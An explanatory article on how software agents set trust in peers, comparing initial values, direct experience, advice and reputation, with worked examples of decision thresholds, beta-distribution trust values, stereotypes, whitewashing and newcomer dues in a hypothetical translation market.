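# How software agents decide which peers to trust: initial values, direct experience, advice and reputation compared

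## What an agent must decide before it relies on a peer

Computational trust is the area of computer science that studies how a program can estimate whether another program will do what it has agreed to do. The problem comes up whenever software acting for one owner hands part of its work to software that belongs to another, as when a purchasing agent orders from a seller's agent or a research assistant pays a translation service for a document. One agent, the truster, must decide whether to rely on another, the peer, and it usually has to pay or hand over data before it can see the result.

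Deciding whether to rely on a peer is difficult in open networks. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes these as systems under no central control, where agents with different owners and aims come and go as they please. Several agents may offer the same service at very different quality. An agent can also sell poor goods, leave as soon as the buyer pays, and rejoin later under a new identity with a clean record.

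Contracts give an agent only limited protection when it relies on a peer. In *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), Jøsang and Ismail point out that in online trade it is often unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction, and that a lawsuit often costs more than the contract is worth. Software can enforce some contracts without a court. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero want agents to sign contracts that run as code, release payment once the result passes a check, and penalize breaches automatically. This works for a program that must pass its tests or a proof that a machine can verify, but for open-ended research, they say, the truster needs either a peer it trusts highly or expensive supervision. They advise splitting a job until each piece can be checked, but concede that negotiating and checking can cost more than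 a small task is worth.

An agent that has verified a peer's identity must still decide whether to rely on it. Authentication establishes who a party is, and access control limits what outsiders can do with an owner's data and machines. Both protect the owner of a resource from intruders. Jøsang (2007) points out in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that a truster who buys a service has the reverse problem, because the danger comes from the provider it has chosen. A provider with a genuine identity can still supply false information, and that may not even be illegal where the provider lives. Jøsang's example is the padlock icon in web browsers. Banks used to tell customers to look for it as a sign of safety, until fraudsters set up imitation bank sites and browsers displayed the padlock there too.

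### Trust and reputation

Most computational models start from a definition that the sociologist Diego Gambetta gave in 1988. In Jøsang's restatement, trust is the subjective probability with which one party expects another to perform a given action on which the first party's welfare depends. Because the probability is subjective, two trusters with different evidence can hold different values for the same peer without either being mistaken. It also applies to only one kind of task. If Alice trusts Bob to look after her child and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car, that gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with her child. A *trust value* is the truster's own estimate, for one kind of task, of the probability that a peer will do what it agreed to do.

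This definition leaves out motives. Ramchurn and colleagues include them, describing trust as a belief that the other party will keep its word even though it could gain by breaking it. A truster that sees only results often cannot tell why a peer failed, since a late delivery looks the same whether the peer was overloaded or dishonest. Tomašev and colleagues complain that today's AI agents are too opaque for anyone to tell incompetence from malice. A probability covers both causes of failure without distinguishing them, which is a drawback because a dishonest peer may behave well until the stakes are high.

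Reputation is what a community in general thinks of a peer, and everyone in the community can see it. Jøsang distinguishes it from trust with the example "I trust you despite your bad reputation," in which the speaker has private knowledge of the person and gives it more weight than the reputation. Tomašev and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for AI agents. They define reputation as the public record of an agent's past reliability and trust as private to the agent that delegates the task, so an agent with a high reputation may still not be trusted enough for a high-stakes task. However, they use "trust" for both the delegating agent's belief and the threshold that belief must meet, and it is useful to keep the two separate.

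A truster has four things to go on:

- It can set an *initial value*, which is the trust value it gives a peer before it has any evidence about that peer.
- It can use *direct experience*, the outcomes of its own past dealings with the peer.
- It can ask for *advice*, a report from an adviser that it has chosen and can hold to account for past reports.
- It can look up the peer's public *reputation*, a score that some system computes from the reports of many agents, most of them unknown to the truster, and shows to all.

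Ramchurn and colleagues add reasoning from a peer's motives, but models of this kind assume that the truster knows those motives, which it seldom does when the peer is a stranger. According to Jøsang, direct experience usually carries the most weight of the four, and a truster that has none often has to rely on what others report.

### Where the question came from

In 1994 Stephen Marsh, then a doctoral student at the University of Stirling, developed a formal model of trust that programmers could build into artificial agents. Auction sites such as eBay were the first to let strangers rate each other after a sale. eBay's score, the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, was easy to understand, but Jøsang thought it gave a poor picture of the people being rated. File-sharing networks such as Gnutella and Freenet faced a harder problem because every machine both supplied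 and fetched files, any of them might pass on a virus, and no central office kept records. Each participant therefore had to collect reports from its neighbours. Academic proposals multiplied, but Jøsang complained in 2007 that researchers usually designed new systems from scratch and seldom built on one another's work, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

AI agents that hire and pay one another have renewed the question of which peers to trust. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace for such agents (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). The agents settle very small payments automatically and build lasting reputations with no human involved (Ramesh, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, 2026). Public registries such as ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents and their ratings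 on the Ethereum blockchain, support the same kind of trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect a very large agent economy to emerge without anyone planning it, at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. If they are right, people will not be able to approve each new supplier, so an agent will need a rule it can compute itself.

### The decision threshold

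Let *p* be the truster's trust value for the peer. If the peer performs, the truster gains *G*; if the peer fails, the truster loses *L*. The average result of a deal is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

The sociologist James Coleman's rule of 1990, as James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, states it, is to trust when the expected gain *pG* exceeds the expected loss (1 − *p*)*L*. Multiplying out gives *pG* + *pL* > *L*, and dividing by *G* + *L* gives the *decision threshold*, the lowest trust value at which dealing pays on average:

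deal if *p* ≥ *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The trust value a truster needs before relying on a peer depends only on the ratio of its possible loss to its possible gain. At exactly that value, it breaks even on average, so relying on the peer does no harm. If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the truster needs a trust value of 0.5. If the loss is nine times the gain, it needs 0.9, and at ninety-nine times, 0.99. Two peers with equally good records can therefore receive different answers, as James notes, because their deals put different amounts at risk.

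The rule assumes that refusing has a payoff of zero. James describes a more general version by Snijders and Keren, which compares the deal with whatever the truster would get by refusing. Let *x* be the payoff when the peer performs, *z* the payoff when it fails and *y* the payoff from refusing, each measured by its usefulness to the truster. The threshold is then (*y* − *z*) / (*x* − *z*). The formula fits an example from Jøsang, in which people in a fire drill refuse to climb down an old rope from a third-floor window, but use it in a real fire when there is no other way out. Their estimate of the rope has not changed, but staying put is now worth much less to them, which lowers the threshold.

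Besides trusting a peer or refusing to deal with it, a truster can deal with it under supervision. In James's own model, an employer either trusts a worker or pays to monitor them, and a monitored worker is more likely to do the job, so the choice depends partly on what monitoring costs. More important here, James also finds that Coleman's rule takes *p* as given and doesn't explain where it comes from.

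In 1993 the economist Oliver Williamson objected that if trust is a probability, the word adds nothing to the concepts of probability, utility and risk that economists already have. That seems correct for the threshold, since its formula contains only a probability and two payoffs. Jøsang replies that models of risk do not cover how to gather the evidence behind the probability, protect it from tampering and pass it around a network, which is where nearly all the difficulty lies.

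An agent must also consider losses it could not survive. Averages are a poor guide for an agent that stakes everything on a single deal, though they work well over many small ones. The cognitive scientists Falcone and Castelfranchi held that some possible damage is too great to accept, however unlikely it is and however large the reward. Jøsang and Lo Presti proposed a milder rule, under which an agent should risk at most the fraction *p*^(λ/*G*) of its capital, where *p* is the trust value, *G* is the possible gain and λ expresses the agent's caution. With λ at 10,000 and a possible gain of 1,000, the agent can stake about 35% of its capital at a trust value of 0.9, but only about 11% at 0.8. The simple threshold is enough for deals that are small relative to the agent's capital.

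### A market with good and poor peers

Suppose a truster buys translations from other agents and resells them. A success earns it 1 unit. A failure costs it 4, because it has paid the peer, must quickly find a replacement and must compensate its customer. The threshold reliability is 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8, and a deal with a peer of reliability *p* is worth 5*p* − 4 on average.

The market has two kinds of peer that look the same. Good peers make up 30% of the total and succeed 98% of the time. Poor peers make up the other 70% and succeed 70% of the time.

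| Peer | Chance of success | Average worth of a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.98 | 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 4 = +0.90 |
| Poor | 0.70 | 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.50 |
| Stranger picked at random | 0.784 | 0.3 × 0.90 − 0.7 × 0.50 = −0.08 |

Poor peers deliver more often than not, so one or two dealings will frequently make them look fine. They are unprofitable only because a failure loses so much more than a success earns. A truster that deals once with every stranger loses an average of 0.08 per deal, so it would do slightly better to refuse them all and earn nothing. If it could recognise the good peers and deal only with them, it would earn 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27 for each stranger it met. That is the most that any evidence, from advisers, ratings or anywhere else, can be worth when the truster deals at most once with each stranger. The possible gain is much larger when the truster can return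 to a good peer repeatedly.

If a contract included an enforceable penalty that reliably returned half the loss, the truster would lose only 2 on a failure and the threshold would fall to 2/3. Even a poor peer would then be worth 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10 a deal, so the truster could hire any peer. An alternative supplier raises the threshold. A truster that already has a good peer with time to spare earns 0.90 by going back to it, so under the general formula a newcomer must reach (0.90 + 4) / 5 = 0.98 for a one-off deal with it to be as good. From here on, the truster loses the full 4 on a failure, and refusing is worth 0.

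### Turning a record into a trust value

An agent cannot observe a peer's reliability directly, so it must use the peer's past successes and failures to estimate the probability that the peer will succeed. The raw success rate is inadequate because it gives a peer with one success in one dealing the same 100% score as a peer that has succeeded in all of a thousand dealings.

The standard method treats the reliability itself as an unknown quantity *p* between 0 and 1 and keeps a curve over its possible values, high where a value is plausible and low where it is not. Before any dealing the curve is flat, which is the uniform start: every reliability is equally plausible. Each outcome then reshapes the curve by Bayes' rule. A success is more likely from a reliable peer, so the truster multiplies the height of the curve at each *p* by *p*. After a failure it multiplies by 1 − *p*. With *r* successes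 and *s* failures the curve is proportional to *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s*, and scaling it so that the area beneath it equals 1 gives

*f*(*p*) = [(*r* + *s* + 1)! / (*r*! *s*!)] *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s*.

Statisticians know this as the *beta distribution*, usually with the parameters α = *r* + 1 and β = *s* + 1. Its mean is α / (α + β), and that mean is the trust value:

trust value = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

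The effect is the same as if the truster had begun with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Jøsang and Ismail built a reputation system on this formula, and they illustrate it with seven successes and one failure, which give 8/10 = 0.8. (They call 0.8 the most likely value of the reliability. It is the average; the curve peaks at 7/8.)

For the translation buyer, three successes and no failures give an average of 4/5 = 0.8, exactly the threshold. The curve after three successes is 4*p*³, which leaves a 41% chance that the true reliability is below 0.8. A record of 79 successes and 19 failures also gives 0.8, but with far less doubt. The doubt makes no difference for a single deal, because the deal's expected value depends on *p* only through its average. It matters a lot to a truster that expects to deal again, because an uncertain peer may turn out to be reliable, and the truster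 can drop it if it does not.

If the fourth dealing fails, three successes and one failure give a trust value of 4/6, or about 0.67. The next deal is then worth 5 × 4/6 − 4, a loss of about 0.67 on average, so the truster should stop. A trust value of 0.8 requires at least 4*s* + 3 successes against *s* failures, so repairing a single failure takes four more successes. That brings the record to seven successes and one failure, the case that Jøsang and Ismail plotted.

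In the beta formula, Jøsang and Ismail let a partly satisfactory job add 0.5 to both *r* and *s*, and they suggest giving expensive transactions more weight than cheap ones. A fraud they recount shows why. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned in part through honest sales, and the buyer backed out only at the last moment. The formula assumes that a peer's reliability is fixed and that its past dealings are representative of future ones. A seller who behaves well in small sales in order to cheat in a large one breaks both assumptions.

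The flat starting curve also has a weakness. It puts every stranger at (0 + 1) / (0 + 0 + 2) = 0.5, whereas the average peer in this market succeeds 78.4% of the time. Both figures are below the 0.8 threshold, so a truster that applies it strictly to each deal separately will reject every stranger, including good peers, and will never see the three successes that could have changed its decision.

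## Choosing the first trust value for an unknown peer

A truster must give a stranger some initial value before there is any record to compute it from, so the value has to rest on an assumption. The simplest assumption is a fixed attitude towards strangers. In 1999 the computer scientists Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur distinguished four: unconditional trust, conditional trust, conditional distrust and unconditional distrust. A truster with an unconditional attitude keeps it whatever happens, while a conditional attitude changes with experience. (They also classified the ways in which trust rises and falls once dealings begin.)

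In the translation market, unconditional trust loses 0.08 a deal on average, because the truster accepts every stranger and goes on using the poor ones. Unconditional distrust earns nothing. With conditional trust, the truster deals with a stranger until failures give it a reason to stop. With conditional distrust, it waits for favourable evidence before dealing with a stranger. If its own dealings are its only source of evidence, it never deals, so it behaves as if its distrust were unconditional.

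### Marsh's basic trust and dispositions

Marsh's 1994 model replaced the fixed attitude with a number that the truster learns, called its *basic trust*. This number sums up the agent's experience with everyone it has dealt with, in every kind of situation. It describes how trusting the agent is in general, not how much it trusts a particular peer. Marsh later explained in a textbook chapter, *And so, to Calculations*, that a truster with no other information about a new agent starts from its basic trust. Good experiences therefore raise the starting value for the next stranger, and bad ones lower it.

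Marsh measured trust on a scale from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He left out +1 because an agent that trusts blindly has stopped considering the peer. He advised against giving anyone −1 at a first meeting, since an agent that did so would have great trouble getting any joint work done. A value of 0 could mean that the truster had never met the peer, had no view either way, or had seen good and bad conduct that cancelled out.

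A truster that remembers several earlier trust values must reduce them to one, and Marsh described three dispositions that do this differently. An optimist takes the highest value it remembers from similar situations, a pessimist takes the lowest, and a realist usually takes the average. In his example, an agent remembers the values 0.54, 0.21, 0.25, 0.34 and 0.98, but only the situations behind 0.21 and 0.25 resemble the present one. The optimist therefore uses 0.25, the pessimist uses 0.21, and a realist would usually use the average, 0.23. An optimist's trust also rises more after good conduct than it falls after bad, while a pessimist's falls more after bad conduct than it rises after good.

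Suppose the translation buyer has met three translators, which succeeded in one out of one, two out of two and five out of five dealings. With the uniform start, their trust values are 0.67, 0.75 and 0.86. The buyer has no record of a stranger, so it can only base the stranger's first value on these three. An optimistic buyer gives the stranger the highest value, 0.86, and deals. A pessimistic buyer gives it the lowest, 0.67, and refuses. A realistic buyer gives it the average, 0.76, and also refuses. All three buyers have the same evidence, so their decisions differ only because of their dispositions.

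Marsh tested the dispositions with simulated agents that wandered around a grid and played the prisoner's dilemma whenever two met. In this game, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Neither optimists nor pessimists had a real advantage. An optimist with high initial trust could get a more suspicious agent to cooperate, but one with extremely high initial trust kept cooperating long after a reasonable person would have given up, and lost heavily. The difference between dispositions shrank as Marsh shortened the agents' memories, and a memory of about ten encounters with each agent seemed to be enough.

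### No evidence and bad evidence

A designer who does not want to build in a disposition can start every peer at 0.5, the average of the flat curve. The usual justification is the principle of maximum entropy, under which an agent without evidence should choose the curve that assumes the least. But 0.5 is not neutral once the truster compares it with a threshold. A truster with a threshold of 0.5 accepts every stranger, while the translation buyer, whose threshold is higher, refuses them all, although both know equally little.

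A peer that the truster knows well can also have a trust value of 0.5, for example after ten successes and ten failures (11/22). But under the flat curve, a stranger has a 20% chance of a true reliability above 0.8, compared with about 0.1% for the peer with twenty dealings. The stranger may therefore be worth a try, while the other peer almost certainly isn't.

Yu and Singh (2002), in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, argued that a truster using a single probability cannot separate a lack of belief from disbelief and has to represent ignorance artificially, as equal odds. They used Dempster–Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a set of possibilities without favouring any one of them. The truster divides a total weight of 1 among three statements: the peer is trustworthy, the peer is untrustworthy, and the peer could be either. The weight on "either" represents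 ignorance, so the truster puts all the weight there for a complete newcomer.

To set the weights, the truster rates the quality of each of the peer's latest responses from 0 to 1, using up to ten responses in Yu and Singh's simulations. The share of responses rated above an upper threshold becomes the weight on "trustworthy", the share below a lower threshold becomes the weight on "untrustworthy", and the rest goes to "either". The truster deals with the peer if the weight on "trustworthy" exceeds the weight on "untrustworthy" by at least a set margin.

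In Yu and Singh's method, the truster records ignorance separately from distrust but doesn't use it when deciding whom to trust. It accepts a peer if the weight on "trustworthy" exceeds the weight on "untrustworthy" by at least a set margin. Both weights are 0 for a newcomer, so any positive margin excludes it. Yu and Singh suggest that a truster could set the margin to 0 to admit newcomers, but this also admits a peer with ten successes and ten failures, whose two weights are equal. The weights also depend on the shares of good, middling and bad responses, not on the number of dealings. A single good response puts all the weight on "trustworthy" and leaves none for uncertainty. Ten middling responses put all the weight on "either", the same as for a newcomer.

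Subjective logic ties ignorance to the amount of evidence. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, introduced the *opinion*, which consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, adding up to 1. To these the truster adds a *base rate* *a*, the share of successful dealings to expect from a peer of this class when nothing else is known. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope (2006), in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, give the conversion from a record of *r* successes and *s* failures:

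*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A stranger has *u* = 1 and nothing else. The peer with ten successes and ten failures has *b* and *d* of about 0.45 each and *u* of only 0.09. The trust value is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty set by the base rate:

trust value = *b* + *a* × *u* = (*r* + 2*a*) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

With a base rate of *a* = 0.5, this is the beta formula of Jøsang and Ismail. Any other base rate divides the two imaginary initial dealings unevenly between successes and failures. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) gives an example with *b* = 0.4, *d* = 0.2, *u* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.9, for which the trust value is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. Those figures correspond to two successes and one failure, a record that would give only 0.6 with a base rate of 0.5.

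In the translation market, the correct base rate is 0.784, the average success rate of all peers. The table compares the results of using this rate with those of the uniform start. Its last column gives the exact answer for a truster that knows 30% of peers are good and 70% are poor, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which kind it is probably dealing with.

| Record | Start of 0.5 | Base rate of 0.784 | Exact value |
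| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No dealings | 0.50 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Three successes | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The base rate is the right initial trust value for a stranger, but the formula then changes that value too much after each outcome. A starting weight of two imaginary dealings suits a market where reliabilities vary very widely, but here every peer's reliability is either 0.70 or 0.98. A weight of about nine imaginary dealings would fit this market better and give a trust value of 0.81 after one success. The truster therefore has to estimate both how reliable strangers are on average and how much they differ.

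### The starting deadlock

Even with the corrected base rate, the translation buyer still refuses every stranger, because 0.784 is below its threshold. The mistake is to apply the threshold to one deal at a time, which ignores the information gained from dealing with a stranger. That information is useful to a truster that has more jobs to place.

Suppose the truster gives one job each to 100 strangers, 30 of them good and 70 poor. It loses 8 in total. On average, 29.4 of the good peers and 49 of the poor ones succeed, and the truster drops the rest. If it gives each remaining peer another job, it earns 29.4 × 0.90 from the good ones and loses 49 × 0.50 on the poor ones, for a profit of 1.96. Each further round earns the same amount, so the truster recovers its loss by the fifth round after the trial. One trial job per stranger is a very crude filter, but it is profitable if the truster has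 six jobs, including the trial, to give each peer it keeps.

A longer trial does much better. Suppose the truster has 100 jobs to place one after another. It tries strangers in turn, drops any that fails one of its first ten jobs, and gives all remaining jobs to the first that passes. About 82% of good peers and 3% of poor ones pass, so the peer it settles on is good 93% of the time. On average it tries about four strangers, spends 19 jobs on trials and makes a profit of about 70. It would have made 0 by refusing everyone, lost 8 by using a new stranger for each job, and made 90 with a good peer from the start.

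This calculation assumes that strangers are plentiful, that a good peer can take on all the work, and that peers behave the same after the trial as during it. If these assumptions hold, a patient truster should accept an average loss of 0.08 on its first deal with a stranger.

A truster should stop trying unknown peers once it has found a good one. Another trial would leave it 0.98 worse off, since it would lose 0.08 instead of gaining 0.90, and no peer in this market is better than the one it has. In a market where some peers are better still, or where good ones decline, a truster that never looks again will miss better peers. Player (2019), in *Trust assessment in the context of unrepresentative information*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Warwick, criticises trust models in general for leading agents back to the same few partners, so that the agents grow more uncertain about everyone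 else and fail to discover better partners.

Such a truster's record is also a bad guide to strangers. In the example above, about 94% of the 100 jobs succeed because most of them go to a peer the truster selected for reliability. A truster that used this figure as its basic trust, or as its base rate, would expect to earn 0.70 from a deal with a stranger but would lose 0.08. It should estimate the base rate only from its first dealing with each peer. Player instead has agents check whether their data are diverse enough to apply to the peer in question, and assess the peer another way if they are not. In simulation this raised the agents' average reward, most noticeably where they had little data.

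### Estimating from visible features

A truster often knows something about a stranger before dealing with it, such as who operates it, what it charges or which certificates it lists. If peers with a given feature have tended to perform well, the truster can give a newcomer with that feature a higher initial value. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) call such an estimate a stereotype in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, which builds on a model they first proposed in 2010.

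In their model the truster records the visible features of its past partners and the trust value it reached for each. From these records it learns a decision tree, a series of questions about features that ends in a predicted trust value. For a newcomer, it follows the tree and uses the prediction as the base rate *a* in the formula above. The stereotype has less influence as evidence comes in, because the base rate is weighted by the uncertainty *u*, which falls to a half after two dealings, a fifth after eight and a tenth after eighteen.

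In the translation market, suppose that 80% of good translators and 20% of poor ones list a certificate. Of 100 strangers, 24 good ones and 14 poor ones have it. Strangers with the certificate have an average reliability of 0.88, well above the threshold, and a deal with one is worth +0.38 on average. Those without it average 0.73, and a deal with one loses 0.36. A truster that deals once with each certificate holder and refuses everyone else earns 0.146 per stranger it meets, more than half of the 0.27 it could earn by recognising every good peer. Some strangers now start above the threshold, so there is no deadlock.

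The gain disappears if poor translators can copy the certificate. Once more than about 62% of them display it, dealing with certificate holders loses money. If all of them do, each such deal loses 0.14 on average, which is worse than choosing strangers at random, because the only translators the truster then turns away are good ones without certificates. A tree learned from older dealings will keep recommending certificate holders until its record includes enough failures.

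Features are therefore more useful the harder they are to fake. Tomašev and colleagues propose cryptographically signed credentials in which another agent vouches for one specific skill, such as translating legal documents. A poor translator cannot forge the signature, but the truster then has to decide whether to trust the issuer.

Features can mislead even when nobody fakes them. A truster with a short record may see a pattern that is only chance, such as translators with long names doing better. Player tested for this by giving simulated agents some visible features unrelated to their behaviour and adding random error to the features that were related. For a truster without representative data, the thesis presents a stereotype method that compares agents' visible tags and needs no past record.

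A mistaken stereotype can also go uncorrected because the truster avoids the peers that would disprove it. Of the 62 strangers without a certificate, 6 are good, but a truster that refuses them all will never find out. It also wouldn't notice if the certificate went out of fashion and half of the strangers without one were good. As with the starting deadlock, the remedy is to try a few of the peers that the stereotype rules out.

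Peers may react to being stereotyped. Şensoy (2014) modelled this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player's bias towards or against the other player enters its trust evaluation. A bias in one player could give the other an incentive to cheat. Even when only one player was biased, that bias could determine the level at which their mutual trust settled. The incentive to cheat makes sense when the bias is negative, because a peer gains little by performing well if the truster will think badly of it anyway. Its failures then seem to confirm the prejudice.

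Agents can also share their stereotypes, which Burnett and colleagues call stereotypical reputation. This helps a truster with no experience of its own, but a mistaken stereotype will presumably spread as easily as a sound one. Burnett and colleagues also show how an agent can use stereotypes to detect unwanted bias in the opinions it receives.

### Limiting what a stranger can damage

It is better for a truster to break the deadlock by changing the terms of the deal, while keeping its estimate of 0.784, than by inflating every stranger's trust value above 0.8. The inflated value would make the truster expect a profit from deals that lose money on average. It would also benefit any peer that drops a bad record and returns under a new name.

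A truster can reduce the average loss from trying an unknown peer by making the first job smaller. This doesn't change the threshold, since the gain and the loss shrink in proportion. If the first job is a tenth of the usual size, the average loss on it falls from 0.08 to 0.008, and the truster learns as much from the result, provided that the small job is equally difficult.

A success is weaker evidence that a peer is good when the job is easy. On an ordinary job, a success multiplies the odds that the peer is good by 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4. On a very easy text, which good peers translate correctly 99% of the time and poor ones 95%, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.04, so it takes about eight such successes to equal one on an ordinary job. A truster that wants to test a translator with few jobs should therefore send it a difficult page from a real contract rather than a greeting card.

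Supervision lowers the trust value at which a deal is worthwhile. Suppose the truster can pay 0.20 per job for a reviewer who catches bad translations early, reducing the loss from a failure from 4 to 1. At trust value *p*, a supervised deal is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*) − 0.20, or 2*p* − 1.20, which is positive above 0.6. An unsupervised deal is worth 5*p* − 4, which exceeds the value of a supervised deal when *p* is above about 0.93. The truster should therefore refuse peers below 0.6, supervise those between 0.6 and 0.93, and rely on the rest without review. A stranger at the base rate of 0.784 gets supervised work and earns the truster 0.37 per deal. The initial value still matters, because a truster that starts strangers at 0.5 refuses them even when supervision is available.

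Tomašev and colleagues propose a general version of this for AI agents, which they call graduated authority. Agents with little trust work under strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with very little intervention. They do not say how high the caps should be or how quickly they should rise. Each truster would have to work that out from the cost of supervision and the size of the possible losses, as in the example above.

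A truster risks more than money. A translator also sees the document, and a peer with access to the truster's accounts or files could do far more harm than spoiling one job. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent may hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, based on safety certificates, membership of an organisation or a sufficient reputation score. In fields such as healthcare, they want the truster to grant access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a person has approved it. An agent that delegates part of a job should pass on only the permissions that part requires. They add that tasks which need little background information are easier to isolate, and so safer to give to less trusted agents. By that reasoning, the translation buyer should start a stranger on text that it would not mind seeing published.

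A peer can take advantage of graduated limits by performing well on small jobs until the truster raises the cap. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar trick, in which an agent inflates its public reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The truster can defend itself by keeping a separate record for large jobs, which starts empty, and using the trust value from small jobs only as the base rate. Suppose a translator has succeeded in twenty small jobs, which gives it a trust value of 0.98, and then fails in its first large one. With a single record for both kinds of job, its trust value is still 0.94, and the truster will probably send it another large job. With separate records, its trust value for large jobs falls to 0.65, and it goes back to supervised work.

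## Newcomers who can change their names

Supervising strangers and refusing peers with bad records protects a truster only if refused peers stay refused. In an open network, a refused peer can return under a new name, which researchers call *whitewashing*. Feldman and Chuang explain in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* that networks tolerate whitewashing because letting peers choose new names freely makes joining easy, which helps a network grow. This freedom also makes a returning cheat look exactly like an honest newcomer.

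If peers can change names freely, any peer whose trust value falls below the initial value can return to it by taking a new name. A higher initial value therefore weakens the penalty for failure. If strangers start at 0.5, a translator with one success and one failure has a trust value of 0.5 and gains nothing from a new name. If strangers start at the base rate of 0.784, the same record gives 0.64, and the translator needs four successes in total before its old name is worth more than a new one. With this higher start, a translator that fails its first job drops to 0.52, which is too low even for supervised work, but under a new name it returns to 0.784 and gets another job.

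Whitewashing also makes strangers worse on average. Suppose each poor translator uses three names while each good one keeps its first. Then only one new name in eight belongs to a good translator. A stranger's average reliability falls from 0.784 to 0.735, and an unsupervised deal with one loses 0.325 instead of 0.08. The ten-job trial still works, but the truster tries about eight strangers instead of four before one passes, and the one that passes is good 81% of the time instead of 93%.

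Supervised work is less vulnerable. With a reviewer, a job from a poor translator still earns the truster 0.20 on average, so poor translators that keep coming back do it little harm. The truster loses 1.20 on each job it gives to a deliberate cheat, which delivers nothing usable. Once cheats make up more than about 23% of the strangers it meets, supervised trials lose money too.

### Paying dues

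Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much cooperation is lost when people can change their names freely. In their model, a large population repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn 0. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but any player can take a new name for free before a round.

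If players could not change names, a one-round punishment would be enough to deter cheating. Players would cheat anyone who had cheated in the previous round. A cheater would gain 1 immediately and lose 2 in the next round if it was still playing, so cheating would be worthwhile only if more than half the players left each round. When players can change names freely, this rule fails because a cheater can return as a newcomer and the others will cooperate with it.

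The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. This works in theory, but a single accident, such as a dropped connection that looks like cheating, ends cooperation for everyone. In a large population, such an accident happens in almost every round.

The arrangement that survives slips is one in which newcomers pay dues. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who cheats it with some probability *q*. Otherwise everyone in good standing cooperates. Now consider an established player that cheats, gaining 1, and changes its name. With probability 1 − α it is still there in the next round, as a newcomer. If it meets an established player, it loses 2 whenever that player cheats it. If it meets another newcomer, which happens with probability α, it loses the extra 1 it could have made by collecting dues itself. Ignoring slips, the dues deter cheating if

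(1 − α) × *q* × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1, or *q* ≥ 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer's average payoff in its first round is then slightly below zero, compared with 1 if everyone trusted it.

Each time a player cheats a cooperator, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is 0.5% if 1% of players leave each round, 5% if 10% do, and 18% if 30% do. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where slips are rare and α is below 0.3, no equilibrium does noticeably better. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make a restart unattractive, and shifting payoff from newcomers to established players creates that gap with the least loss. Feldman,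 Papadimitriou and colleagues similarly found in *Free-Riding and Whitewashing in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (2004) that penalising all newcomers hurts a network's performance badly only when turnover is high.

The proof also gives a reason not to start newcomers on small jobs. Both sides then earn less and nobody receives the difference, so small jobs are a more wasteful deterrent than full-sized jobs on worse terms, though they still limit what a truster can lose. Every player in the game can do the job and only has to choose to, whereas some translators in the market are poor at it. Dues can remove a poor translator's reason for coming back under a new name, although they cannot make it competent.

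Lower prices for newcomers, the obvious form of dues in the translation market, don't stop a serial cheat that takes payment in advance, because it can collect the reduced price, disappear and do the same under another name. Dues work when the newcomer has to deliver first. Friedman and Resnick cite a study of online trading in cards for the game Magic, where the trader without a reputation had to send a card before receiving one. A buyer of translations could likewise pay newcomers only after checking the work, though an honest newcomer then risks never being paid.

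### Judging strangers by recent strangers

Dues fall on honest newcomers even when hardly anyone is whitewashing. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, tried to charge them only when necessary, with a policy that treats the next stranger as recent strangers have behaved. The probability of helping a stranger is

*r* = services strangers have provided / services strangers have consumed.

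The ratio leaves out refusals because a peer in a file-sharing network can ignore a request without anyone knowing that it had the file. Each player stores only *r* and assumes that the two counts add up to a constant *k*, which was 10 in the simulations, so old behaviour gradually loses its influence. Suppose *r* starts at 1, which makes each count 5. If a stranger takes a service, *r* falls to 5/6, or 0.83. After five strangers have taken without giving, it is 0.45. One stranger who gives then raises it to 0.60.

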